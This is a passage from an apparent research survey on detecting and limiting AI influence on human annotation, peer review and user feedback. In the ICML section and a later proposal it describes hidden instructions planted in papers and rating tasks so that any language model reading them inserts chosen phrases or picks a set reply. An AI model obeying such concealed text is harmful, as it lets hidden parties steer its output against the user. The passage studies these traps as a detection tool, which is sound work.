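A developer worried that users are being misled or flattered could replace their feedback with a model's judgments. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give a reason not to in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had models revise faulty answers with and without a user's complaint, then had a stronger model judge which revision was better.

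In the controlled part of the study, a model planted faults in answers to 500 difficult questions and wrote the complaints a user might make. Some answers left out a crucial detail, so that a command to delete inactive accounts, for instance, deleted every account. A large model repaired 86.3% of the answers without a complaint and 95.6% with one that explained how to fix the fault. For a small model, the rates were 42.7% and 77.9%. Even a complaint that only said the answer was wrong helped somewhat.

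The judging model often failed to recognise these improvements. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the cases in which the large model fixed the fault only when given the complaint. The judge preferred the fixed answer in 54.6% of them, and otherwise chose the faulty one or called a tie. It chose correctly at least 96% of the time when it compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the planted fault. It was less accurate when the two revisions also differed in other ways, and seems to have given too much weight to style.

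The judge's errors were also related to the errors of the model it judged. As a judge, the large model recognised 87.7% of the small model's successful repairs on questions where the large model could fix the fault unaided, but only 72.2% on questions where it had needed the complaint. A model is therefore less reliable at judging faults it can't correct unaided, which are the ones a developer most needs someone else to find.

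The researchers then took 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Giving the models these complaints raised the large model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%. When a revision succeeded only with the complaint, the judge preferred it to the revision made without the complaint in just 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. These figures are less certain because another model decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

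The controlled results show that a correct complaint is valuable, but they are limited in a different way because the complaints were correct by design, whereas real users are sometimes wrong. About half of the real complaints also failed a filter that checked whether the advice would apply to anyone asking the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan is making a fair request, but hasn't found an error.

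Still, users can learn things that neither a model nor a hurried annotator can detect from the text. A programmer who runs the suggested code finds out whether it works. In the earlier recursion, outside evidence of this kind pulled both people and the model back towards the right value. A complaint about a particular fault also gives the developer something to check, unlike general approval.

A developer could verify the faults users report and train on the corrections, so that training doesn't reward the model merely for pleasing the user. This would preserve much of the value that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in user feedback. It would do little against flattery, because users who like a flattering answer have no reason to complain about it.

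## Checks on who made a label and how

A developer can try to keep labels independent by controlling what labelers paste, which tools they have open and who does the labeling. These checks address copying and sometimes anchoring, but not influence.

### Requests and obstacles

The simplest measure is to ask people not to use AI. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* tested this on 720 Prolific workers, who earned £10 an hour for summarising scientific abstracts. The researchers directly asked some workers not to use a language model, asked others only to do their best to summarise in their own words, and made no request of the rest. They also varied how hard the abstract was to copy by showing it as ordinary text, as an image, or on a page that blocked copying and pasting. They randomly assigned each worker to one of the nine combinations.

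The classifier estimated that 27.6% of summaries came from AI when workers faced no request or obstacle, and 15.9% when they received a direct request and saw the abstract as an image. Each condition had only about 80 workers, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Across all nine conditions, three of the four measures significantly reduced AI use. The fourth, the indirect request, lowered it by about two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

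If the copying rate fell from 27.6% to 15.9% in the worked example with five annotators, the majority would be wrong on 20% of the items the model gets wrong, down from 35%. That is still well above the 6% for unaided annotators.

Only 11 of the 31 workers whom strict signs identified as AI users admitted it. The signs were an impossibly short completion time and traces of ChatGPT's web page in the pasted text. Another 31 workers whom the signs missed also admitted AI use, so the signs identified 11 of the 42 who admitted it, or 26%. If they identified the same share of all AI users, a rough estimate of the total is 31 / 0.26 ≈ 118, or 16% of the workers. The true number would be higher if people who hide their AI use also leave fewer traces, and lower if some of the admissions were false.

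The measures also had drawbacks. Blocking copy and paste removes one of the best signs of AI use, and a worker who uses AI after being asked directly not to has more reason to deny it afterwards. Workers who received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's essential keywords in their summaries. The drop was similar among summaries classified as human-written, so losing AI help does not fully explain it. The researchers suspect that the request made people reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract.

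The obstacles are less effective now that assistants can read images and work without copying and pasting. A direct request is still easy to make, but it shows only that the developer told people the rule. The drop to 15.9% is an average, so it doesn't show whether a particular worker followed the rule.

### Text detectors

Software that recognises AI-written text has improved greatly since the 2023 studies of crowd workers. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on 36,427 documents. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model from Google, each recognised 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts reliably known to be written by humans, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini one.

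One of the paper's authors works for Pangram Labs and another for Google DeepMind. But independent researchers have found similarly few false alarms. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran an earlier version of Pangram on 5,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged one.

It is harder to predict how much AI text a detector will miss, because people keep switching to new models. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models rewrite 4,000 abstracts, then trained their own detectors and set them to flag 1% of human abstracts. For 20 of the models, they could test detectors trained only on the same company's earlier models. These detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites by each of 18 models, but only 27% of those by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Meta's Muse Glimmer. Pangram also missed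 most of Muse Glimmer's rewrites.

Retraining on every model helped, but there was still a trade-off between catching AI text and wrongly flagging human text. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors side by side, one for each model, the detectors caught nearly all the AI text but wrongly flagged 12% of human abstracts, because each detector added its own false alarms. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse Glimmer's rewrites. A supplier's detection rate from last year may therefore be badly wrong for annotators who have since changed assistants.

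#### Text with two authors

Detectors do worst on text that a person wrote and an AI system then edited. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on reviews of scientific papers. They started with 3,499 reviews written in 2017 or earlier and had language models produce several kinds of AI-assisted review for the same papers. The table shows how two commercial detectors labelled three kinds of review. The results for AI-assisted reviews come from the harder part of the test.

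| Kind of review | Pangram says "AI" | GPTZero says "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human, with no AI help | 0% | 1.0% |
| Human, polished by AI for grammar and clarity | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Written by AI from a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |

Suppose a project lets annotators use AI to polish their explanations but not to write them. Of 1,000 explanations, 50 come entirely from AI, 300 are polished with AI and 650 are unaided. Pangram would flag about 49 of the AI-written explanations and nine of the polished ones at the rates Saha and colleagues measured. About one in six flagged explanations would come from someone who had followed the rules.

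The result also depends on what counts as an edit. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of lightly AI-edited abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. That study used different texts, edits and cut-offs, so its figures do not contradict the 3%, but they show that a single published error rate may not hold under other conditions. Two good detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them as human.

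Even a tiny error rate adds up for someone who writes a lot. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) notes that false alarms become more common per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submits several. An annotator may write hundreds of explanations. If the false-positive rate is one in a thousand and errors are independent, her chance of at least one false accusation over 500 texts is

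1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%.

If the errors instead come from personal style, fewer people will be accused, but they will be accused repeatedly, and a supplier may mistake the repetition for proof of guilt.

#### Whose ideas they are

An annotator's label is not independent if she takes an assistant's answer about which reply is better, even if she explains the choice in her own words. Desai and colleagues tested whether detectors can recognise AI ideas in human wording. Their data include stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of a small sample, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%, and a detector built for the purpose in 68%.

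This could become useful for longer written feedback. But a story contains many choices of plot and structure, and the reason for a rating may be only one sentence. The documents in the full comparison averaged 751 words, so these error rates may not hold for very short answers. At present, a "human" verdict shows at most that a person probably chose the words.

### Keystroke and screen records

Typing records show how a text was written. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* recommends logging the time between key presses, backspace use, mouse movements and switches to another window. AI agents have trouble imitating all of these consistently, although newer ones have begun to vary their mouse movements.

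It is harder to tell someone who is composing from someone who is typing out a finished text. People who compose tend to pause longer before difficult passages. Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, reports a correlation of 0.35 to 0.55 between a passage's complexity and the delay between keystrokes during composition, and below 0.15 during transcription. A statistical model using seven such features from 4,971 writers reached an AUC of 0.83, meaning that, given one randomly chosen example of each kind, it would rank them correctly 83% of the time.

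An AUC of 0.83 is too low to justify dismissing anyone. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest writers would catch only about 16% of transcribers. Condrey works for a company called Writerslogic, and other researchers should check the result before suppliers rely on it.

Screen recordings are better evidence when annotators label by clicking, because clicks have no writing style and leave almost no typing record. A recording can show that an annotator read both replies and had no AI assistant open on that device, but not what she consulted elsewhere. Switching to another window doesn't prove that she used AI, since a careful annotator may leave the page to check a fact.

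### Supervised work and proof of personhood

Supervising annotators in a test centre or office closes most of these gaps. A supervisor can check the annotator's identity, supply the computer and make sure she has no other device. Supervision provides the strongest available evidence that a label is an unaided judgement, but it can't show whether the annotator has absorbed an assistant's standards over the preceding months.

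Supervision costs more and limits the pool to people who can travel to the site, but a developer does not have to supervise everyone. If remote work costs $20 an hour and supervised work costs $50, supervising 5% of the hours would raise the average cost by 7.5%, to $21.50. That may be reasonable for an answer key used to test several models, but it would be hard to justify for every thumbs-up.

A more basic problem in much remote work is that nobody knows how many people are behind the accounts. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes a digital credential that lets someone prove to a website that she is a real person without revealing who she is. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a person and gives each person only one credential. She then uses a separate cryptographic pseudonym on each website, so websites can't link her activity and the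 issuer can't track it.

A data supplier could use this to limit each person to one account, at least if it accepted a single issuer. Fraudsters could no longer invent a hundred respondents, and someone dismissed for copying could not simply register again. But the credential certifies only that a real person obtained it. That person could lend or sell it, or log in and hand the task to an AI agent. Even if they enter the answers themselves, the credential doesn't show whether an AI chose those answers.

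Such a credential would also make suppliers' mistakes more serious. If a supplier wrongly bans a worker now, she may be able to start again with a new account. With a credential, the ban could follow her until the supplier lifts it, so a supplier that adopts such credentials needs a working appeals process.

### AI-written peer reviews

Peer reviewers score other people's work and explain their scores, as paid annotators do. Machine-learning conferences have published detailed figures on AI use, which data suppliers have not.

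In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and applied it to later years. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), it flagged two of 3,824 reviews from 2022 and 2023, 7% of those from 2024 and 20% of those from 2025. At the journal *Nature Communications*, the share reached 12% in 2025. The detector flagged so few of the early reviews that it probably rarely mistakes older human reviews for AI. But Shen and Wang used one model to write all the AI training examples, so the detector may miss reviews written by other models.

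The 20% is close to Pangram's estimate of 21% for the ICLR reviews discussed earlier, but Saha and colleagues doubt that all of those reviews were fully AI-written. Pangram usually applies the "AI" label even when a model has expanded a person's own main points, so a review with that label may still express a human's judgement. ICLR now requires reviewers who use a language model to disclose it and take responsibility for the output, which gives organisers a chance to distinguish such reviews from fully AI-written ones.

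#### ICML's hidden markers

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. One banned language models, apart from incidental use through tools such as search engines and spellcheckers. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge the work. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced the ban.

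The conference's organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's file to include both phrases in the review. A language model would read the instruction, but a person normally wouldn't see it. If both phrases appeared in a review, someone checked that the reviewer wasn't merely commenting on the hidden text. The organisers found 795 such reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers from offenders who had been required to review because they had submitted papers themselves.

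This evidence is much stronger than a detector's result because it does not depend on writing style. The chance of drawing any particular pair of phrases was below one in ten billion. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, designed the statistical test to limit the risk of even one false accusation across all the reviews, without assuming anything about how people write. The organisers put that risk at about one in 10,000 for ICML.

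The organisers said the test was easy to circumvent, especially because word of it had spread early in the review period, and that it might catch only the most careless copying. In trials before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. A match shows only that the reviewer used a model at some point, and the organisers made no claim about the quality of the review.

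In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), who include several of the organisers, measured compliance with the same ban in two other ways. They attribute the 497 rejections to 398 author-reviewers, whereas the organisers' post attributes them to all 506.

| Measure | What it counts | Result under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden markers | Reviews with both planted phrases | 1.5% of reviews |
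| Anonymous survey | Reviewers who said they had used a language model | 22.5% of reviewers |
| Pangram | Reviews labelled "AI" or "mixed" | 48% of reviews |

The markers detect only one way of using AI, while the survey includes people who only asked a model to explain a paper. The survey's figure may still be too low, because fewer than a tenth of those eligible answered and the conference excluded people it had caught. Pangram's figure comes from a sample of reviews and may include some that were polished with grammar tools the ban allowed. Violations still seem to have been many times more common than the 1.5%. Suppliers' counts of dismissals, discussed earlier, could understate violations by a similar factor.

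ICML also provides rare evidence on whether a ban changes the ratings. The organisers randomly assigned one of the two policies to some of the reviewers who would accept either. Pangram labelled 48% of reviews as human under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy, so the ban had some effect. Yet when both groups reviewed the same papers, their average scores differed by only 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.07.

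This could still be compatible with *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025), which found that AI-generated reviews consistently give higher scores, because the permissive policy added AI to only about 13% of reviews. If AI had raised the score by half a point in each of those, the overall average would have risen by about 0.06 (0.13 × 0.5), which is just within the interval. Much of the extra AI use was for polishing and reading, which may not affect scores. An unchanged average is also weak evidence of independence, because an assistant could raise some papers' scores and lower others'.

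#### Could markers work for ratings?

One of the survey tests described earlier hid an instruction in a multiple-choice question, so the method can also work when annotators click an answer instead of writing one. Repeating such a test would give stronger evidence about one annotator. Suppose a developer hides an instruction in each of 40 comparisons, telling any language model to pick reply A or reply B, with the letter chosen at random. An annotator working without AI would match the instruction about 20 times, whatever her preferences. An annotator who gave every comparison to a model that picked the instructed reply 80% of the time would match about 32 times. An unaided annotator would have about a one in 11,000 chance of matching at least that often.

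The developer would have to discard labels that matched the hidden instruction, because the instruction would have corrupted any answer that came from a model. Screen readers, which read text aloud to blind people, might also read out the instruction, so a match would not always prove AI use. The test would be of little use for detecting an annotator who consulted a model only on the hardest comparisons, where copying may do the most damage.

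### Trust, privacy and pay

The NeurIPS conference adopted hidden markers later in 2026, and some reviewers objected. The computer scientist Sören Auer said in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) that a trap presuming bad faith damages the relationship peer review depends on. He had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden text. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, replied that researchers there had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues copying reviews from AI without any effort.

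Both have a point, and the harm to authors seems avoidable. If a developer tells annotators in advance that it tests for AI use, without explaining how, the annotators can decide whether to accept the work on those terms. A contractor who depends on the next project may not dare to complain to journalists about a test they dislike, as a professor can.

Monitoring also collects information that suppliers don't need. A screenshot can capture a private message or a bank balance. Written explanations may reveal who the annotator is. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous ICML reviews from 2020, using only the text. The risk falls mainly on people who have published a lot online, since models rarely identified writers they had no information about. Even so, a supplier that promises annotators anonymity should not pass their raw explanations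 to every client.

A developer can reduce the harm to workers by deciding separately whether to use a label and whether to penalize the person who made it. It can drop a doubtful label from an answer key on fairly weak evidence and still pay for the work. Dismissing a worker or withholding pay should require much stronger evidence, such as a marker match, and the worker should have a chance to reply first. Dropping labels needs monitoring even when no one is penalized, because a detector that often flags people with a certain writing style would remove their opinions from the data.

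Pay affects how much checking a project needs. In the Prolific experiment, workers who admitted AI use finished in 22% less time, which at a fixed price per summary amounts to 28% more pay per hour. Hourly pay would remove this incentive, but the supplier would then have to verify the hours, so some monitoring would still be needed. ICML reviewers who admitted inappropriate or doubtful AI use often blamed their workload and lack of time, and reviewers asked the conference to assign fewer papers.

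Some also proposed that the conference provide its own assistant and log its use. In annotation, such a log would record which labels people made with the assistant's help and the answers it gave. It would let honest workers report AI use without risking their jobs, and let the developer keep assisted labels out of its tests. The log would not cover other assistants, so a label with no entry could still have been made with AI help.

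## Tests for dependence in the labels themselves

Process records can't show what an annotator consulted on another device. But people who use a model's answers also repeat its mistakes, so a developer can look for those mistakes in the finished labels.

### Mistakes that people rarely make

The simplest test uses questions on which a model reliably makes a mistake that few people make. Suppose an assistant always says that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, and 5% of people give the same wrong year when they answer unaided. The developer mixes this question and others like it into the annotators' ordinary work. Let s be the share of all labels that contain the mistake, and q the rate at which unaided people make it. If copiers always repeat it, the earlier formula for correcting a detector's results gives the copied share as

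c = (s − q) / (1 − q).

If the mistake appears in 33.5% of the labels, c = (0.335 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.30, so annotators copied about 30% of these labels.

With 400 labels, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 35%, but only if annotators decide separately each time whether to copy. If 20 people each answer 20 such questions, and each person either always or never copies, the 400 labels contain little more information than 20 would, and the interval widens to roughly 10% to 50%. A developer should therefore spread the questions over many annotators.

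The estimate can be far off if any of these assumptions fails:

- Annotators use the model with the known mistake. If half of the copies came from another assistant that answers correctly, the estimate would be 14% instead of 30%.
- The model makes the mistake every time, and copiers leave it in. If it survives in only a share m of the copies, the denominator becomes m − q. With m = 0.8, the same data imply that annotators copied 38%.
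- The rate q comes from similar people who answered the same questions without AI. If their true rate were 15%, the copied share would be 22%.
- Annotators copy on these questions as often as on the rest of their work.

An anchored annotator who follows the model's suggestion also repeats its mistake, so the formula counts her label as a copy.

The developer has to measure q, because a question that a model gets wrong may also mislead people. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) describes a model that replaced the human participants in a language survey. The model made unexpected errors on filler questions where the expected answer was "no", apparently because it tends to say yes. These might have made good test questions, but the original study had not reported how people did on them.

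Any answer that models give much more often than people do, whether right or wrong, can help estimate how many responses were copied from AI. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people they flagged for AI use, 16 (35%) named a scientist, most often Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 (0.7%). If the same rates applied to a new survey in which 10% of participants named a scientist, the copied share would be (0.10 − 0.007) / (0.35 − 0.007), or about 27%.

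Another question asked for the shape of a red ball. About 80% of the flagged participants answered "sphere" or "spherical", while 69% of the others said "round" or "circle", so at most 31% of the others can have said "sphere". The dinner question is the better test, although fewer flagged participants gave its typical answer, because people so rarely name a scientist that even a few such answers stand out. With 200 answers and a true copying rate of 10%, the margin of error would be about 8 points for the dinner question and 14 for the ball question. All these rates are rough, because the flags do not prove AI use and most of the flagged participants came from a different platform than the others.

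### Why high agreement is not a sign of copying

A developer could instead compare each annotator's labels with a model's answers and treat unusually high agreement as a sign of copying. That works only if honest people agree with the model less than copiers do.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared 13 models with three human coders on 14 tasks from published political science studies, such as deciding whether a speech treats climate change as a security threat. The coders were the researchers themselves, all doctoral students, who labelled 100 texts per task without discussing them. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

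On the seven tasks where the humans agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61. Every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the humans. On the other seven tasks, the humans' alpha was 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. The models also agreed less with people on texts that people themselves labeled differently. On the first seven tasks, the models matched one human's label about 89% of the time when the other two humans agreed, but 66% of the time when those two disagreed.

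Agreement therefore depends mainly on how clear the task is. An annotator who secretly copied a recent model would agree with careful colleagues about as often as an honest annotator would, and perhaps more often on an unclear task. A rise in agreement over time is also weak evidence of copying, because clearer instructions can cause the same rise. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the instructions for one task, alpha among the human annotators rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with those annotators.

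Flagging people whose labels closely match a model's could single out the wrong people. Nakamura and colleagues also had 165 crowd workers label 20 texts each. On the clearest texts from two of the tasks, the models matched the doctoral students' labels 96% of the time and the crowd workers' labels only 68% of the time, so a rule based on high agreement would flag the students rather than the crowd workers.

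Low agreement can at least rule out large-scale copying. The models agreed with each other 98.6% of the time on those clear texts, so workers who copied any of them would have submitted nearly the same labels. If the labels they did not copy were no worse than coin tosses, they copied at most (0.683 − 0.5) / (0.986 − 0.5), or about 38%. The true share is probably much lower, because people who read clear texts should do better than chance.

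The case for equivalence has some gaps. The coders had not trained together, and a trained team might agree with each other more than with any model. GPT-5.5 also helped write the instructions everyone followed, which may have favored the models. To address the concern about instructions, Nakamura and colleagues added three tasks with instructions from other researchers, and the best models again agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

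The result may not extend to every kind of label. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tests whether agreement stays about the same when a model's labels replace a person's. It did for a set of film ratings but not for political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. A developer would have to repeat the comparison for each task, using labels from people known to have worked without AI.

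### Scoring annotators against each other

Agreement between annotators is more useful after the developer removes the part of it that a model's answers explain. Zhang and colleagues, whose formal definition of independence appears earlier, propose a way to do this.

The developer has a model answer the questions and groups them by the model's answers. One group might contain all the comments that the model labels toxic. Within this group, the developer checks whether two annotators give the same label more often when they rate the same comment than when they rate different ones. If they do, the model's answer can't explain the extra matches, because it is the same for every comment in the group. Presumably both annotators noticed something in the comments themselves.

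Conditional mutual information measures how much one annotator's answers reveal about another's when the model's answer is already known. For each pair of answers a and b, and each model answer z, one calculates

P(a, b | z) − P(a | z) × P(b | z),

the difference between how often the pair occurs on the same question and how often it would occur by chance. The measure adds up the sizes of these differences and gives more weight to answers that the model gives often. It is zero if the annotators have nothing in common beyond what the model's answer explains.

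Zhang and colleagues turn this into a score for each annotator:

1. Take a question she answered and a colleague who also answered it. Add a point if their answers match.
2. Take another question that the colleague answered and to which the model gave the same answer. Subtract a point if her answer to the original question matches the colleague's answer to this one.
3. Repeat this for many questions and average the results, weighting each model answer by how common it is.

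For yes-or-no questions, a match usually means the same answer. With more options, two answers count as a match if they occur on the same question more often than they would by chance.

Suppose yes and no are equally often correct, and the annotators and the model are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. Two honest annotators agree on 68% of questions. An honest annotator and one who copies the model also agree on 68%, so the agreement rate can't be used to identify the copier. Among questions the model answers the same way, the honest pair's answers match 68% of the time on the same question and 56% of the time on different ones. The score is the difference, 0.12. The copier gives the same answer to every question in that group, so she matches her colleagues equally often in both cases and scores zero. But if she had copied another equally accurate model, with errors unrelated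 to those of the developer's model, she would also score 0.12.

Zhang and colleagues prove that careful work earns the highest expected score under certain conditions. If annotators answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest, careful answers must have more in common with each other than copied answers have with each other or with careful ones, after accounting for the developer's own sample of the model's answers. The condition for anchored answers is much stricter. The developer's sample must explain nearly all of the connection between different people's copied answers, and between those answers and the truth.

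The team checked these conditions on toxicity labels for 3,459 social media comments and on 10,461 comparisons between two model-written replies. The strict condition for anchored answers generally failed. The condition for copying usually held if the developer and the copiers used the same model. The one exception was on the preference comparisons, where two runs of GPT-4 had more in common after accounting for a third run (0.256) than two people did (0.225).

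Two annotators who copied GPT-4 could therefore score higher than two honest ones if the method paired them. This matters little when copiers are rare, because the method then compares them mostly with honest annotators, but copiers could score high if copying were widespread.

To test the scores, Zhang and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the annotators with simulated copiers, and replaced others with people who clicked at random or nearly always chose the most common answer. The table shows, as an AUC, how well each method ranked honest annotators above cheats on the preference comparisons. The "low" value is the AUC that one in ten simulated crowds fell below.

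| Scoring method | GPT-4 copiers: average | GPT-4 copiers: low | GPT-3.5 copiers: average | GPT-3.5 copiers: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Agreement beyond chance | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Estimated individual error rates | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Agreement beyond the model's answers | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Older methods could identify people who copied GPT-3.5 as outliers because its answers differed enough from human ones. When people copied GPT-4, those methods sometimes did worse than chance, ranking copiers above honest annotators. Copying from current models is probably more like the GPT-4 case, because such models closely match careful people in Nakamura and colleagues' study.

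The simulated copiers copied every answer, so these results are weak evidence about someone who consults a model only on the hardest comparisons. If the developer doesn't know which model annotators use, Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with each likely model and keeping the lowest score. An honest annotator who happens to agree with the model on almost every question would also score near zero, so a low score is a reason to look at someone's work more closely, but not to dismiss her.

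A developer could also train a classifier on examples of human and model ratings. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried this without written comments in *Who's Your Judge?*. Given four ratings at a time, a small language model distinguished human from model ratings almost perfectly when each rating scored several qualities separately (AUC 0.996). It did much worse with simple preferences between two answers (AUC 0.645). Asking annotators for several scores per reply might therefore make copying easier to detect. The developer would still need example ratings from the models that annotators use.

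### Randomly assigning AI help

When a project supplies AI help itself, the developer can measure the effect directly by randomly choosing which annotators receive it. Apart from random variation, the groups should then differ only in whether they received help. The developer could make this a permanent audit by withholding help from a random tenth of the annotators.

Suppose 200 annotators label items that the developer knows the model gets wrong. The 100 who see its suggestions repeat its error on 30% of the items on average, and the 100 who work without suggestions make the same error on 12%. If individual rates have a standard deviation of 15 points in both groups, the difference is

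18 ± 1.96 × √(15²/100 + 15²/100) ≈ 18 ± 4 percentage points,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 22 points. This calculation treats each annotator as one observation. If everyone labelled 50 items and the developer treated all 10,000 labels as independent, the margin would shrink to less than two points. That would be misleading, because some people rely on suggestions much more than others.

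It's better to randomise which annotators see suggestions than which items come with them. An annotator who sees a model's suggestions for half of her items may carry its tendencies over to the other half, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did with a network's bias. Comparing the two halves would then underestimate the effect.

Secret AI use in the unassisted group also hides part of the effect. If a quarter of that group used the same model, the groups' rates of AI use differ by only 75 percentage points, and the estimated effect of using the model is 18 / 0.75 = 24 points. ICML's randomly assigned review policies had the same problem, because many reviewers seem to have used AI despite the ban.

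The developer could look for secret copying by randomly assigning some annotators to supervised work and letting the rest work remotely as usual. Supervision may also make people slower or more careful, so the most informative comparison is how often each group repeats the model's known mistakes.

People told to use AI may not use it as they would on their own. In a pilot study, Xu and Malkin randomly assigned 88 student volunteers to use a language model or not to use one. The students did not browse other websites during the survey, though online participants often do. Some also submitted the model's long answers without shortening them, which made those answers easy to spot. Such a trial can measure how AI help affects labels, but not how often annotators use it by choice.

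### Comparing new labels with old ones

Known-mistake questions, scores based on colleagues and random assignment all compare people who work today, so they miss a habit that everyone has picked up. Suppose years of using an assistant have raised the rate at which people wrongly answer 1859 unaided from 5% to 12%, and annotators copy 30% of their labels from it. The mistake appears in 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.12 = 38.4% of the labels. A developer who measures q on supervised annotators today gets 12% and calculates (0.384 − 0.12) / 0.88 = 0.30. This estimate of copying is correct, but it leaves out the rise in unaided errors from 5% to 12%.

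Random assignment also fails to detect the rise, because the rise affects both groups and cancels out of the difference between them. Scores based on colleagues rank annotators relative to each other, so a change that affects everyone doesn't make anyone stand out.

Labels collected before these assistants existed provide a baseline that the assistants can't have affected. The developer gives today's annotators the same items with the same instructions and compares the results. In the Suez Canal example, using the old rate of 5% would give (0.384 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 35%, which includes both copying and influence.

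Old labels can also differ from new ones for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose students choose the plainer of two replies 60% of the time and everyone else 50%. If the share of students among annotators falls from half to a fifth, the overall preference for plain replies drops from 55% to 52% without anyone changing their mind. A change of supplier could matter far more, since Xu and Malkin flagged about ten times as many participants on Mechanical Turk as on Prolific. The task can also change, since an insult may lose its force or a comment may refer to events that annotators no longer remember.

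A baseline from a different task is a poor substitute for one from the same task. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) had AI agents imitate the original respondents to three surveys from before 2020. Their detector compares each respondent with five people known to have answered the survey themselves. Signs of AI included answers of more even length and fewer blank questions. The detector's average AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.61 for the best existing method in each setting. It fell to 0.69 when two of the five reference responses came from AI, and the detector also did worse with references from another survey. These tests don't address drift, because the human answers and the imitations were both responses to the old surveys.

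Old labels are also much more valuable if they are private. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) criticises studies that tested ChatGPT on datasets whose labels were online before its training data ended, because the model may have learned those labels. An annotator who copied such a model's answers could reproduce the old human labels, and a comparison of old and new labels would then show no change.

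Inviting the original annotators back, as PRISM-X did, would keep changes in who is rating from affecting the comparison. Suppose annotators who have become heavy users of assistants now choose polished replies ten percentage points more often than before, while those who rarely use AI do so four points more often. The six-point difference is a better estimate of the effect of heavy use than the full ten points. It could still be wrong if heavy users changed for other reasons, or if the others picked up the same habits from them. The estimate also combines four percentages, one for each group before and after, so its margin of error is about five points even with 1,600 independent ratings behind each percentage.

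### Which kinds of dependence each test can find

| Test | Copying | Anchoring | Influence on some annotators | Influence on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-mistake questions | Yes | Yes | Only if they learned the mistake itself | No, if q comes from today's annotators |
| Scores that account for a model's answers | Yes, if extensive and from a known model | Not reliably | Not reliably | No |
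| Random assignment | Yes, if chance decides who can copy | Yes | Only influence that develops during the work | No |
| Labels from before AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but mixed with other changes |

Running several tests on the same project can narrow down the cause of a shift. Suppose annotators choose polished replies ten percentage points more often than annotators did in 2021, and a randomly chosen supervised group shows the same rise. Secret copying from AI is then an unlikely explanation, but the rise could still come from AI's influence on the annotators' own judgment, a different mix of annotators or a general change in taste.

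## What to certify when people's views were formed with AI

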